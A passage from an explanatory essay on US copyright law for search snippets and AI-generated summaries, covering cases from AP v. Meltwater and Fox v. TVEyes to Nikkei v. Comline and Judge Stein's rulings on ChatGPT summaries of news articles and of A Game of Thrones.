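AP had licensed three of Meltwater's competitors to distribute excerpts or snippets. One licence covered headlines and the first 140 characters of a story, less than half of what Meltwater took from the opening alone. Meltwater had won what it called a "mega-contract" from an AP licensee and had bid against AP for work with the House of Representatives.

Cote acknowledged that counting lost licence fees as market harm can become circular. Following earlier Second Circuit decisions, she counted only fees from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed markets". AP already had such a market, since Meltwater's rivals were paying licence fees for the same use.

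Cote assumed that search engines make transformative use of copyrighted work, and wrote that helping people sift the internet and directing them to sources "would appear to be a transformative purpose". But she found that Meltwater had not shown it did this.

No appeals court reviewed her decision. The two companies agreed to drop their remaining claims in July 2013, according to Justia's docket for *The Associated Press v. Meltwater U.S. Holdings, Inc. et al*. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive but do not have to follow it.

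### Ten minutes of television

The Second Circuit considered a similar service, TVEyes, three years after its Google Books ruling, and its decision bound the trial courts below it. TVEyes recorded more than 1,400 television and radio channels around the clock and made the broadcasts searchable, mainly through their closed captions. Business and professional clients paid about $500 a month to search for a word and play clips that began 14 seconds before someone said it and ran for up to ten minutes. They could play as many clips as they liked and save, download and email them.

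Fox News sued TVEyes, whose service let clients search for video clips. The trial judge allowed the search function and let clients watch and archive the clips they found, but did not allow downloading or unrestricted emailing. On appeal, Fox challenged the viewing of clips but not the search function. The Second Circuit ruled for Fox in *Fox News Network, LLC v. TVEyes, Inc.* (2018).

Judge Dennis Jacobs, writing for the majority, called the viewing function "somewhat transformative" because it let clients pick out the few minutes they wanted from a month of programming. But clients watched Fox's reports for the same reason as Fox's own viewers, to learn the news, so he found that the first factor favoured TVEyes only slightly.

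TVEyes lost mainly because of how much it showed. News segments are usually brief, so a ten-minute clip was likely to contain everything Fox had broadcast on the topic. Jacobs contrasted this with the limits on Google's snippets. During the lawsuit, TVEyes added a feature to stop clients from playing consecutive clips. The parties disagreed about whether it worked, but it would not have helped much when a single clip was likely to include all of Fox's coverage of the topic.

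TVEyes's success also counted against it. Its clients' payments showed that searchable clips had a market worth millions of dollars, and TVEyes was supplying that market with Fox's programmes without paying Fox. Fox said that TVEyes had once asked for a licence and failed to get one. Jacobs thought this made no difference, because a failed negotiation does not entitle anyone to copy for free.

The licensing argument in TVEyes seems close to the one the same court had rejected in Google Books. The Second Circuit said that copyright owners can demand fees only for uses that would otherwise infringe. That reasoning is still somewhat circular, because whether a use infringes depends on whether it is fair. Judge Leval's distinction between a work and information about it separates the two cases better, since TVEyes's clients received Fox's programmes themselves.

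Judge Lewis Kaplan agreed with the result but doubted that showing clips was transformative. He compared the search function to finding a fish in the sea, and the viewing function to putting that fish, unchanged, on the fishmonger's ice. He also thought the court did not need to decide whether the use was transformative, because the other factors settled the case either way. The Supreme Court later focused in *Warhol* on whether two uses share a purpose, which makes his doubt look stronger.

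After the decision, TVEyes could keep offering its search function, but only because Fox had not challenged it on appeal. The court said it was "neither upholding nor rejecting" the function.

### What separated the winners from the losers

Google and Arriba won their thumbnail cases even though both were businesses and their thumbnails reproduced whole pictures. TVEyes lost even though its purpose was transformative and the first fair use factor favored it. Commercial use, exact copying and transformative purpose therefore do not explain the results on their own.

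The results are better explained by whether someone who had the copy still needed the original. Someone who wanted a photograph needed more than Arriba's thumbnail, but someone who wanted to know what Fox had reported about their company could watch a TVEyes clip instead of the broadcast. Meltwater's links did not change this, because a link is useful evidence that a service directs people to the original only if they have a reason to follow it.

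How much a service may show depends on what it copies from. Meltwater's excerpts ran to about 440 characters, which would be a trivial part of a book but could be most of a very short news story. A fixed percentage would be no better a guide than a fixed length, because thumbnails show the whole picture.

The rulings on market harm are harder to reconcile. Perfect 10 already sold small pictures for phones, but it lost because it could not show that anyone had downloaded such pictures from Google. Fox did not have to identify a lost deal. One explanation is that Meltwater's and TVEyes's customers paid for access to the copied material, which was evidence that people would buy it. Google displayed its thumbnails for free in search results, and this did not establish that anyone wanted them as phone pictures. The courts may also have differed over how much proof to require.

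In both monitoring cases, the service showed a lot of the original, replaced it and entered a market that the owner could claim. The rulings do not settle how the law treats a service that shows very little but still satisfies most readers. A search snippet that gives a football score might be one example, although the score itself is a fact that anyone can use.

### Ordinary snippets in web search and Google News

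At least one US court has ruled on the excerpts in ordinary web search results, but it did not consider fair use. Gordon Roy Parker, a writer who represented himself, sued Google in 2004, claiming among many other things that it infringed his copyright by showing excerpts from his website in search results. Judge Surrick dismissed the claim in *Gordon Roy Parker v. Google, Inc* (2006).

Surrick reasoned that direct infringement requires "volitional conduct", meaning that the defendant must itself cause the copying in some meaningful way. He compared Google to the owner of a photocopier who lets the public use it. Google's software excerpted websites automatically, so in his view Google had not caused the copying in that way.

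The photocopier comparison fits web search poorly because Google sends out its own crawler, keeps the copies and designs the results page. It works for a company that stores whatever its users send. The year after Surrick's ruling, Ikuta held that Google's display of stored thumbnails would infringe unless fair use excused it. The Second Circuit found volitional conduct in the TVEyes case because the company decided what to record, copied it and kept it for 32 days. A court that followed those decisions would probably have to decide whether fair use applied.

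Parker's case against Google carries little authority. The Third Circuit affirmed the ruling in a non-precedential opinion and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as the Eastern District of Pennsylvania noted in Parker's later suit against Yahoo. The law professor Eric Goldman called the Third Circuit's opinion "unhelpfully conclusory" in *Third Circuit Bounces Lawsuit Over Google Groups* (2007).

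The French news agency Agence France-Presse (AFP) sued Google in Washington in March 2005 for $17.5 million, in a case that could have produced a ruling about news. JURIST's *Google sued for copyright infringement by AFP News* (2005) reported that AFP objected to Google News displaying photographs, headlines and the opening lines of stories from AFP subscribers' websites. Google replied that most websites wanted to be in Google News. JURIST expected the case to depend on whether showing small portions of stories for a limited time was fair use.

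Google and AFP settled in April 2007, before the court decided the issue, and AFP withdrew its US suit and a parallel one in France. MediaPost's *Just An Online Minute... Google Settles Lawsuit With AFP* described the settlement as a licensing agreement with undisclosed financial terms, and noted that Google had made a deal with AP the previous August.

AFP's chief executive, Pierre Louette, said that the agreement with Google allowed uses beyond Google's usual "headlines and snippets of text", as quoted in BetaNews' *Google, AFP Agree on Content Deal* (2007). Google may therefore not have been paying for snippets, but for those further uses, to end the dispute, or both. The settlement is some evidence that news agencies can sell online rights, but it does not show that the law required Google to buy them.

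The U.S. Copyright Office concluded in a 2022 report that press publishers did not need new rights against news aggregators (Foglia, 2023, *Do Press Publishers Need Additional Copyright Protections?*). But the Office also considered some aggregation unlikely to be fair use, a view that the News Media Alliance, the publishers' trade body, emphasised in *New Copyright Office Report Correctly Concludes News Publishers Enjoy Copyright Protections*. The Office also wrote that widespread aggregation "may significantly impede" publishers' ability to get paid for their expression.

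No US court appears to have decided whether the ordinary text snippets in web search or Google News are fair use. Google would have a good argument that showing a line or two around a search term, free of charge and with a link to the page, is fair use. Its argument would be weaker for news extracts that always used the lede, especially if the publisher licensed extracts of the same length and could show that most readers never clicked through to the article.

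## Why a summary that restates facts in new words usually does not infringe

Courts decided most of the snippet cases on fair use because the companies had plainly copied protected material. A summary that restates only an article's facts in new words usually does not need that defence.

### Facts, ideas and merger

Section 102(b) of the Copyright Act denies protection to ideas, methods, concepts, principles and discoveries, however the author describes them. Anyone who learns a bookkeeping method from a manual may use the method, and may write a rival manual that explains it in other words. The provision does not mention facts, but judges also cite it when they deny protection to facts. Their more basic reason is that copyright covers only what an author originates, and a reporter who finds out a fact has not created it.

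The leading case is *Feist v. Rural*, which the Supreme Court decided in 1991. Rural, a telephone company in Kansas, refused to license its white pages to Feist, which published directories for a wider area. Feist used the listings anyway, including four fictitious entries that Rural had planted to catch copiers. The Court ruled for Feist because names, towns and telephone numbers are facts, and putting them in alphabetical order was too obvious to count as original. The work Rural had put into collecting the listings did not entitle it to copyright protection.

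A newspaper investigation may take a year and cost a great deal, but once it is published, anyone can repeat the facts the reporters found. Copyright covers how they expressed those facts. It can also cover how they selected and arranged them, if that involved some creative choice, which an alphabetical list does not.

The same rule applies to ideas in novels. In March 2026, a New York judge dismissed a writer's claim that the bestselling "Crave" series copied her drafts of a romantic fantasy. Schliep (2026) reports in *6,000 Pages Of Romantasy Later, Judge Sinks Author's IP Suit* that the judge found copyright does not cover the genre's tropes, such as "hot, sexy, dangerous boys". A summary that describes a novel only in such general terms takes an idea, but one that retells the plot in detail may take much more.

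Some ideas and facts have only a few practical wordings, such as "The central bank raised interest rates by a quarter of a point on Wednesday." If the first reporter to write that sentence owned it, others could hardly report the news. Courts therefore treat the idea and its wording as merged, and protect neither. In 1967 the federal appeals court in Boston applied this reasoning to a Procter & Gamble sweepstakes. The company had copied another promoter's entry rule almost word for word, but the court found no infringement because there were only a few ways to tell people how to enter.

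The merger doctrine helps defend an AI summary that uses single sentences of that kind. It is a much weaker defense for copying a whole article, because a long story can be told in many ways.

### The two observer tests

Courts in New York normally use the "ordinary observer" test to decide whether two works are substantially similar. They ask whether an average person would overlook the differences between the works and conclude that one was copied from the other. When a work mixes protected and unprotected material, they use a "more discerning" version of the test and consider only the similarities in the protected parts. Judge Stein set out both tests in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (US District Court for the Southern District of New York, 4 April 2025).

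The choice of test matters a great deal for news. Anyone who compared a decent summary with the article would think the summary was based on it, since the names, dates and figures would match. Under the more discerning test, those matches do not count, and quotations from people the reporter interviewed count for little because the reporter did not write them. The comparison therefore rests on the phrasing, the sentence structure, and the order and emphasis the reporter gave the facts.

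Judges also consider the work as a whole, including its "total concept and feel", theme, sequence, pace and setting. Stein took that list from a case about whether *Jurassic Park* had copied children's books about dinosaurs. The list suits stories better than news reports, which seldom have an invented setting.

A judge may reject the claim "as a matter of law", without having a jury compare the two works, if they share only unprotected elements or if no reasonable jury could find them substantially similar. Trial judges in New York have often done this on a motion to dismiss, when they already have the works before them.

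### Twenty-two abstracts of Japanese business news

Nihon Keizai Shimbun, known as Nikkei, publishes business newspapers in Japan. Comline Business Data sold English "abstracts" of Japanese news stories. Its editors picked the articles, translators put them into English, and rewriters gave them a consistent style. Each abstract took about 36 minutes to produce. Comline published about 17,000 of them in 1997, roughly a third from Nikkei's publications. Nikkei sued in January 1998.

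Judge Denise Cote, who decided the Meltwater case 15 years later, tried the case without a jury. She found that Comline had infringed 22 articles, awarded Nikkei $220,000 in damages and $200,000 in legal fees, and barred Comline from publishing more abstracts substantially similar to Nikkei's articles. Comline appealed. It admitted working directly from the articles but argued that it had copied only their facts.

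Judge John Walker wrote the Second Circuit's January 1999 opinion, which Go Syfert's *Nihon Keizai Shimbun, Inc. v. Comline Bus. Data, Inc* reproduces. The judges compared the articles and abstracts themselves and agreed with Cote about 20 of the 22.

#### What was wrong with the 20

These abstracts followed Nikkei's articles sentence by sentence, in the same order. Comline's staff had occasionally combined two sentences, split one or moved a fact from one sentence to another. On average, an abstract used about two-thirds of the protectible material in the article. Cote had also found that the facts in the abstracts were arranged in the same groups as in Nikkei's articles, and that the abstracts contained the same conclusions and often the same phrases.

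Cote had relied on a 1977 decision of the same appeals court about a brokerage firm, H.C. Wainwright. The U.S. Copyright Office's *H.C. Wainwright & Co. v. Wall St. Transcript Corp* explains that the firm wrote detailed reports on the strengths, weaknesses and prospects of large companies, and that a weekly newspaper, the *Wall Street Transcript*, printed abstracts of them. The newspaper lost, although it had named Wainwright as its source. The court held that nobody could own the news in the reports, but that copyright did protect a writer's analysis, choice of words and emphasis, and "the way he structures his material and marshals facts".

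#### Why two abstracts did not infringe

One abstract, Exhibit 12E, contained nearly all the facts in Nikkei's article but arranged them differently and used different sentences and phrasing. It took none of Nikkei's expression, so it did not infringe. Cohere's phrase "new and original sentences" comes from Walker's description of this abstract.

The other, Exhibit 21E, was as close a translation as the 20 that infringed, but Comline had copied only the first paragraph of a six-paragraph article, about 20 per cent of the text. The judges thought this was too little to infringe because the article was made up almost entirely of facts, and Walker called it "a close call".

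Walker refused to make 20 per cent a rule. He wrote that a court cannot decide infringement by counting words, and that it takes more copying to infringe a mainly factual work than a wholly original one. Quoting a few lines from a novel might infringe, while a paraphrase of similar length from a factual compilation would not.

A summary can therefore be complete and still lawful. Exhibit 12E might have satisfied a reader as fully as Comline's other summaries, and Nikkei might have lost a sale to it. Judge Leval later reasoned the same way about the student who only wanted to know when Roosevelt caught polio. But Comline's staff had rewritten only one of the 22 articles so thoroughly, and the others were close translations. The case gives a clear example of each but little guidance on summaries that fall between them.

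Comline also argued that the infringement was trivial, since Nikkei published 90,000 articles a year and only 20 of Comline's 17,000 abstracts infringed. Walker rejected both arguments because each article had its own copyright, and a copier cannot excuse one infringement by pointing to what it did not copy. If a publisher has found an AI output that reproduces one of its articles, the AI company will need to show more than that its model rarely reproduces its sources.

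#### Why fair use did not save Comline

Comline also argued that its abstracts were fair use because they reported news, which the Copyright Act lists among the examples of fair use. Walker accepted that this was their purpose, but Comline sold the abstracts commercially, and they were "not in the least 'transformative'" because it had added almost nothing to Nikkei's work. He thought the factual nature of the articles made the second factor neutral at most. The fourth factor strongly favored Nikkei because the abstracts competed with the articles and could replace them.

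On the third factor, the amount taken, Walker reached the same result as Cote but corrected her reasoning. Cote had counted against Comline the fact that its abstracts contained Nikkei's "crucial facts and ideas". Walker pointed out that Comline could lawfully have taken the most important facts in every article, because crucial facts get no more protection than minor ones. The third factor depended on how much of Nikkei's expression Comline had used. In *Harper & Row* and *Meltwater*, it mattered that the copier had taken the most important part, but in those cases the copier had also taken the wording.

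The Second Circuit did side with Comline on one point, reversing Cote's ruling that Comline had infringed Nikkei's trademark by putting the name "Nikkei" in a reference line on each abstract. The court reasoned that readers often value an abstract for its source, which is hard to identify without using its name. On that reasoning, an AI summary can name the newspaper it relies on. But giving credit does not excuse taking too much of the text, as the *Wall Street Transcript* case showed.

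### Bulleted summaries of investigative journalism

Judge Stein used Exhibit 12E as his model when he ruled on AI summaries of news. The plaintiff, the Center for Investigative Reporting (CIR), is a non-profit newsroom that publishes *Mother Jones* and produces the radio show and podcast *Reveal*. It sued OpenAI and Microsoft over word-for-word outputs, which it called "regurgitations", and summaries, which it called "abridgments".

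Stein found CIR's definition of an abridgment "somewhat opaque", but it seemed to mean a detailed summary of an article, often as a bulleted list of its main points. An exhibit to CIR's complaint linked to the articles it said ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot had abridged. Copilot uses an OpenAI model and Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to summarise what it finds on the web.

OpenAI asked Judge Stein to dismiss the part of the claim about abridgments, arguing that the summaries were on their face not similar to CIR's protected expression. He agreed in a short order in March 2025, reported that day by Chat GPT Is Eating the World, and gave his reasons on 4 April. The outputs were bulleted lists or short paragraphs of the facts in CIR's articles. Stein said they differed from the articles in arrangement, sentence structure and phrasing, nearly the same words Walker had used for Exhibit 12E.

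This ruling is more informative to lawyers than a decision that merely lets a claim go ahead. Stein gave CIR the benefit of every factual allegation and still concluded that no reasonable jury could find the summaries substantially similar to the articles. He dismissed the claim with prejudice, so CIR cannot amend it and try again in that court. Further evidence probably would not have helped, because the comparison depended on the texts.

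Stein also dealt with all the summaries together, in two paragraphs, without discussing any one article. The Second Circuit had compared Comline's abstracts with the original articles pair by pair and found one of them a close call. Stein also said little about emphasis and the marshalling of facts, which had counted against the *Wall Street Transcript*. Those may matter more for a long investigation, where the reporter has to build a case, than for a brief item about a company's earnings. Putting a summary into bullet points should not be enough by itself to avoid infringement. A list that followed an article point by point, and kept its interpretation as well as its facts, would look rather like the 20 Comline abstracts that infringed.

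The decision covers only the summaries in CIR's exhibit, and other judges do not have to follow it. Six months later, Stein himself took a different view of ChatGPT's summaries of novels, because a novelist invents the events as well as the wording. CIR's other claims continue. In October 2026, CIR and other news publishers opposed summary judgment, arguing that neither training on their articles nor using them for RAG is fair use, according to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026).

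### An attempt to protect the news itself

Because copyright does not protect facts, a newspaper might turn to another law that does. In 1918 the Supreme Court let the Associated Press stop a rival agency from selling AP's fresh news as its own. The New York Times and eight local newspapers brought a version of this "hot news" claim against OpenAI and Microsoft under New York law.

Federal copyright law overrides most state claims of this sort. For a claim to survive, the publisher must show at least that its information is valuable because it is recent, that the defendant is free-riding on its work, and that this threatens the existence of its product. The Second Circuit defines free-riding narrowly. In 2011 it ruled for a financial news site that had summarised the stock recommendations banks prepared for their clients, partly because the site credited the recommendations to the banks.

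Stein dismissed the newspapers' claim for much the same reason. In their examples, the user had asked for a particular article by its title and often named the newspaper too. Most of the answers repeated the title, so they hardly concealed where the news came from. That reasoning suits those prompts, but it applies less well if someone asks a general question about the day's events and gets a newspaper's scoop with no source attached.

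### Where the near-verbatim idea comes from

The same April 2025 opinion probably helps explain why people think only near-verbatim output can infringe. The publishers had also sued under section 1202(b)(3), part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. The section concerns copyright management information, such as a work's title, author's name and copyright notice. A defendant violates it by distributing a work, or copies of it, while knowing that someone has removed this information without permission. The defendant must also know, or have reason to know, that the distribution will help or conceal an infringement.

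A claim under section 1202(b)(3) requires something close to an identical copy. Stein held that the defendant must have reproduced the work "substantially or entirely". He explained that Congress had been worried about digital piracy. If a partial copy were enough, anyone who posted a few block quotes from an article without its copyright notice could be liable.

Even exact copying failed this test. The outputs in the Times's complaint contained passages from its articles, but only passages. The user had often needed several prompts to get them, and they often came out in a different order from the original. In one exhibit, nearly all of them broke off in the middle of a sentence. Stein ruled that these excerpts were not "copies" of the articles for the purposes of section 1202(b)(3), and dismissed the claim. (The Ziff Davis claim that he later let proceed was under the same law, so chatbot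 output does not always fall outside it.)

The judge did not rule that the excerpts were lawful, and he remarked that someone who distributed a few block quotes might be liable "under other causes of action". One of those is ordinary copyright infringement, and the newspapers' infringement claims went ahead, as did their claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had contributed to infringement by other people. A few copied paragraphs can be enough for infringement but far too little for section 1202(b)(3), so anyone who reads that a judge required near-identical copying by ChatGPT needs to know which claim the judge was discussing.

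A line in *Feist* may have added to the confusion. The Supreme Court wrote that others may copy the facts in a publication, but "not the precise words used to present them". On its own, that sounds as if a copier only has to change the words. But in *Comline*, translating from Japanese into English changed every word, and 20 of the abstracts still infringed. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary, *Nihon Keizai Shimbun, Inc. v. Comline Bus. Data, Inc*, obscures this by describing the abstracts as "often word-for-word translations", where Walker wrote "direct, if not word-for-word".

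### Claims with no similar output

CIR had outputs to show the judge, but other plaintiffs have sued without any, arguing that everything a model produces must infringe if the developer trained it on their work. Judges have been rejecting that theory since 2023, when a group of artists sued over AI image generators. According to the law firm Finnegan, the court told the artists that they could not sue over the output images without showing that these were substantially similar to the training images. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, a group of authors argued that every output of Meta's language model was an infringing derivative work. Knowing Machines' *Kadrey v. Meta* explains that they lost on that point because they had not identified any output that contained their text.

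A similar claim failed in New York in May 2026. Tony Justice, a country singer, had sued Uncharted Labs, the company behind the AI music generator Udio. Judge Alvin Hellerstein dismissed his claim that Udio's outputs were unauthorised derivative works because he had not made specific allegations about them. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Uncharted Labs wins dismissal of two claims in copyright suit* (2026) reports that Justice had 30 days to add some. In another New York case, a freelance artist alleged that Hachette had used AI to turn his artwork into covers for Sandra Brown's novels. Law360's *Hachette Gets AI Book Cover IP Claims Tossed, For Now* reports that the judge found he had not shown substantial similarity between the covers and his art.

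Whitford (2026) points out in *US judges stay true to 'substantial similarity' test* that infringing outputs could also weaken AI companies' argument that training on protected works is fair use.

Justice had also sued Suno, another AI music company, in Massachusetts. Judge Dennis Saylor was less strict there, and in August 2026 he let the claim over Suno's outputs go ahead. Justice had not identified any output that resembled his own songs, but he had supplied about 100 that copied or resembled other people's, and alleged that Suno designed its model to mirror the songs it trained on. Saylor thought it plausible that the model had done the same with Justice's songs. Music Business Worldwide's *Judge refuses to dismiss indie artist's proposed class action against Suno* quotes him as saying there is "no categorical requirement" to produce the infringing work at that stage.

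Suno had objected that Justice could use its tool to look for copies of his songs. Saylor replied in a footnote that whether Justice could generate a copy now was a different question from whether Suno's tool had ever done so. The complaint's 100 examples may explain part of the difference from the Udio ruling, though the two judges also seem to expect different things of a plaintiff. Loeb & Loeb's *Justice v. Suno, Inc* (2026) explains that Saylor still required Justice to make it plausible that a substantially similar output existed, and that Justice will need evidence of one later.

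All of these cases except *Kadrey* concerned music or pictures. A publisher that objects to summaries can usually get one by asking a chatbot, so it has less excuse for suing without an example. It is more likely to have CIR's problem, that the example is not similar enough to the original.

### One news story, three versions

An invented story shows how the tests work on a few sentences. Suppose that a local newspaper publishes this as a complete item:

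> The Calder Street pool began leaking on the day it opened in 1965, and for 61 years the town has gone on topping it up. On Tuesday the council finally did the sums. The pool loses 40,000 litres a day, enough to fill every bathtub on the street, and the repairs would cost $2.3 million. Councillors voted 5–4 to close it in September. Mayor Ana Ruiz, who learned to swim there, cast the deciding vote and left by the side door.

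The newspaper's copyright covers the way the reporter told the story, not the facts of the leak, the vote, the cost or the mayor's swimming lessons. The protected parts are the dry opening, the bathtubs, the decision to hold back the vote until near the end, and the use of the mayor's exit as the last detail.

#### A verbatim snippet

A search engine shows the first sentence to someone who types in "Calder Street pool":

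> The Calder Street pool began leaking on the day it opened in 1965, and for 61 years the town has gone on topping it up.

This copies 25 of the story's 81 words, including some of its most distinctive writing. There were many other ways to say that an old pool leaks, so merger does not apply. A court could well find substantial similarity, and the search engine would then have to rely on fair use. If the same sentence had opened an 800-word article, it would make up about 3 per cent of it, and the search engine could argue that it had taken too little to infringe. Comline was not liable for Exhibit 21E even though it had copied about 20 per cent.

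#### A sentence-by-sentence paraphrase

A chatbot rewrites the item without repeating any full sentence:

> The Calder Street swimming pool has leaked since the day it opened in 1965, and the town has kept refilling it for 61 years. This week the council finally calculated that the pool loses 40,000 litres a day, enough to fill every bath in the street, and would cost $2.3 million to fix. Councillors voted five to four to close it in September. Mayor Ana Ruiz, who learned to swim there, cast the deciding vote and left quietly through a side exit.

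Software that looked for long runs of identical words would find very little in the paraphrase, but its five sentences follow the original's order and keep the same comparison and ending. If a judge removed the facts from both versions, much of the reporter's work would remain in the paraphrase. It is close to what Comline's translators did, and it would probably infringe unless fair use excused it. However, the newspaper could not bring a claim under section 1202(b)(3), because the paraphrase is far from identical to the original.

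#### A reordered list of facts

Another chatbot gives this answer:

> - The council voted 5–4 on Tuesday to close the Calder Street pool in September.
> - Mayor Ana Ruiz cast the deciding vote.
> - Repairs would cost $2.3 million.
> - The pool opened in 1965 and loses 40,000 litres of water a day.

The list shares some wording with the article, including "voted 5–4" and "cast the deciding vote", but these are standard ways to report a vote, and the newspaper could not claim copyright in them. The list starts with the decision, which the reporter had held back, and leaves out the reporter's jokes. Under the more discerning test, there is almost nothing left to compare, so the list should be as safe as Exhibit 12E, even though most of its readers will not need the newspaper's version.

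The result would be the same if the chatbot added that the mayor learned to swim at the pool, because that is also a fact. The newspaper would have a better argument if the list began with the 61 years of topping up, then covered the bathtubs, and ended with the mayor at the side door.

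## When a summary infringes although no sentence is copied

Someone who retells a novel's plot in entirely new words may still be taking what the novelist created, because a novelist, unlike a reporter, makes up the events as well as writing the sentences. On that basis, US courts have ruled against a television guide, a trivia book and a series of picture books. In October 2025, a judge let novelists pursue the same claim over ChatGPT's summaries.

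### How abridgments came to belong to the author

English judges used to be generous to people who shortened other people's books. The leading case is *Gyles v. Wilcox* (1741). Fletcher Gyles, a London bookseller, owned the rights to Sir Matthew Hale's history of English criminal law. His rivals published a shorter version, which dropped obsolete statutes and translated the Latin and French passages. Lord Hardwicke, the Lord Chancellor, said that a book "colourably shortened" to evade the copyright statute would infringe. But he thought a "real and fair" abridgment was a new book, because it showed the abridger's own invention, learning and judgment.

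Twenty years later, another judge refused to act against a magazine that had printed a condensed version of Samuel Johnson's *Rasselas*. The magazine had kept the story and left out Johnson's moral reflections, much as a plot summary would. The book's publishers had already printed an abstract in a newspaper, which helped the magazine because it made it hard for them to argue that another one would hurt sales.

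Justice Joseph Story shifted the emphasis in the 1841 Massachusetts case *Folsom v. Marsh*. Jared Sparks had edited George Washington's papers in twelve volumes. Charles Upham then wrote a two-volume life of Washington for school libraries, copying 353 of its 866 pages from Sparks's edition. Story accepted that a genuine abridgment was lawful, but said it required real condensation and intellectual labour, "not merely the facile use of the scissors". He ruled against Upham's publishers, with some regret.

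*Folsom* matters here for the test Story used, although Upham had copied word for word rather than reworded. Story looked at the nature and purpose of the selections, the quantity and value of the material, and how far the new book might reduce sales of the original or replace it. Congress later based the four fair use factors on that passage. Story also considered the harm to the original author, whereas Hardwicke had mainly considered what the abridger added.

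The old rule lasted a while longer. In 1847, Justice John McLean applied it with open reluctance to an abridgment of Story's own legal treatise. In 1853, a federal court in Pennsylvania held that Harriet Beecher Stowe could not stop a German translation of *Uncle Tom's Cabin*, because a translation was not a "copy" of her book.

Congress gradually reversed this. An 1870 statute let authors reserve the right to translate or dramatise their works, and the 1909 Copyright Act gave them control over any "other version" of a literary work. The 1976 Act created the present right over derivative works, including abridgments. A skilful abridger of a novel is now in nearly the opposite position from the one Hardwicke described, because the author's claim to control an abridgment grows stronger the better it captures the book.

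### A guide, a quiz and four picture books

*Welcome to Twin Peaks* was an unauthorised 128-page guide to the television series *Twin Peaks*. One chapter retold the first eight episodes in detail. In *Twin Peaks Productions v. Publications International* (1993), the Second Circuit found that the guide had taken dialogue from the scripts, 89 lines by one count. It also found the plot summaries substantially similar to the scripts, because they gave the twists and character development in the same order.

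The publisher argued that the guide was fair use because it commented on *Twin Peaks*, a popular show. The court accepted that a commentator often has to describe some of the plot, but this guide described far more than its comments needed. The guide could also replace what the owners sold. Someone who had missed an episode might read the chapter instead of renting the videotape, and the owners had also licensed their own books about the show.

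Beth Golub's *The Seinfeld Aptitude Test* (1994) was a trivia book, not a summary. It asked 643 questions about the comedy series *Seinfeld*, drawn from 84 of the 86 episodes then broadcast, and only 41 of the questions used dialogue from the show. Her publisher, Carol Publishing, argued that she had taken only facts. Judge Walker rejected that argument in *Castle Rock Entertainment v. Carol Publishing* (1998). The name of the actor who plays Jerry is a fact, but a scriptwriter invented the scene in which Jerry puts a Pez dispenser on Elaine's leg during a piano recital. Each correct answer was therefore a small piece of the writers' expression, and the court added these pieces together, treating the series as one work.

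Nobody showed that the quiz had reduced *Seinfeld*'s audience, which grew after the book came out, and the show's network, NBC, gave away copies as a promotion. The fair use defense still failed, for two main reasons. Walker found that the book entertained *Seinfeld* fans much as the show did and offered little commentary on it. He also thought the book occupied a market for *Seinfeld* books that belonged to Castle Rock, even though Castle Rock had shown little interest in publishing a quiz. He reasoned that an owner may choose to stay out of a market without opening it to everyone else. This rule is demanding for copiers because it counts lost sales that the owner never tried to make.

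*Penguin Random House v. Colting* (2017) concerned KinderGuides, illustrated books that retold *Breakfast at Tiffany's*, *The Old Man and the Sea*, *On the Road* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* for young children. The guides told each story in short, simple sentences without the adult themes, then added a few pages of analysis, quiz questions and notes on the author. The defendants argued that they had used only the novels' "fictional facts". *Castle Rock* had already rejected that argument, and Judge Jed Rakoff ruled for the publishers and estates.

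The defendants' best fair use argument was that the guides were educational. Rakoff thought the pages of analysis were too slight to make the rest of the book fair use, which he wrote "is not a jacket to be worn over an otherwise infringing outfit". He identified harm to the market for authorised children's editions, which the copyright owners could enter whenever they liked, even though hardly anyone would buy a picture book instead of Kerouac's novel.

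### ChatGPT and *A Game of Thrones*

The authors suing OpenAI relied on this line of cases when OpenAI asked Judge Stein to dismiss their claim over ChatGPT's outputs. At a hearing on 8 October 2025, OpenAI argued that the authors had sued over the copying of their books from the internet but had not alleged that ChatGPT's summaries infringed too, according to the law firm Banner Witcoff. The authors had not attached the outputs to their complaint, but Stein considered them because the complaint referred to them, according to another firm, Ervin Cohen & Jessup. He denied OpenAI's motion on 27 October.

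Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Can't Nix Claims ChatGPT Outputs Infringe Copyrights* (2025) reported that the judge relied on two outputs, both about George R.R. Martin's books. One was a summary of *A Game of Thrones* of about 580 words, roughly 0.2% of the novel's 305,507 words by OpenAI's count. It followed the novel's three main storylines: the intrigue at court that ends in Ned Stark's execution, Jon Snow's service on the Wall, and Daenerys Targaryen's rise from frightened bride to mother of dragons.

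The other output was an outline for an alternative sequel to *A Clash of Kings*, the second novel in Martin's series. The prompt had asked for a story that diverged from the real third novel, and ChatGPT proposed *A Dance with Shadows*, with a new claimant to the throne from a distant branch of the Targaryen family. A press report on Currier's ethics blog described the judge as reading "fan fiction".

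Stein thought a jury could find both outputs substantially similar to Martin's books. He wrote that the summary conveyed the "overall tone and feel" of the novel by repeating its plot, characters and themes. It did not include "every intricate plot twist and element of character development", a phrase from *Twin Peaks*, but he thought it was "most certainly" an attempt to condense the setting, plot and characters. He used the more discerning observer test, which sets aside stock characters and themes and abstract ideas. He added in a footnote that the ordinary observer test would have led to the same result, according to IPWatchdog's *OpenAI Loses Bid to Dismiss Multi-District Class Action Over ChatGPT Outputs*.

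Stein also held that the authors had adequately alleged actual copying. That is plausible for the summary because OpenAI had allegedly trained its models on the books, although the plot could also have come from reviews and fan sites.

OpenAI's best precedent was Stein's own ruling, six months earlier, that ChatGPT's summaries of news articles did not infringe. He distinguished it in another footnote, where he repeated his reasons for it. One was that the summaries differed from the articles in style, length and sentence structure. This is the weaker reason, because a 580-word summary also differs from a 694-page novel in length and sentence structure, and probably in style. The stronger reason is that the news summaries restated facts, whereas a novelist owns the events in the novel.

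The ruling is also narrower than the headlines about it. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion denying OpenAI's motion to dismiss claim* (2025) quotes Stein as saying that most of the authors' other examples were "significantly less detailed" than the two he discussed. He did not need to decide whether those less detailed examples could infringe.

### Are book reports now illegal?

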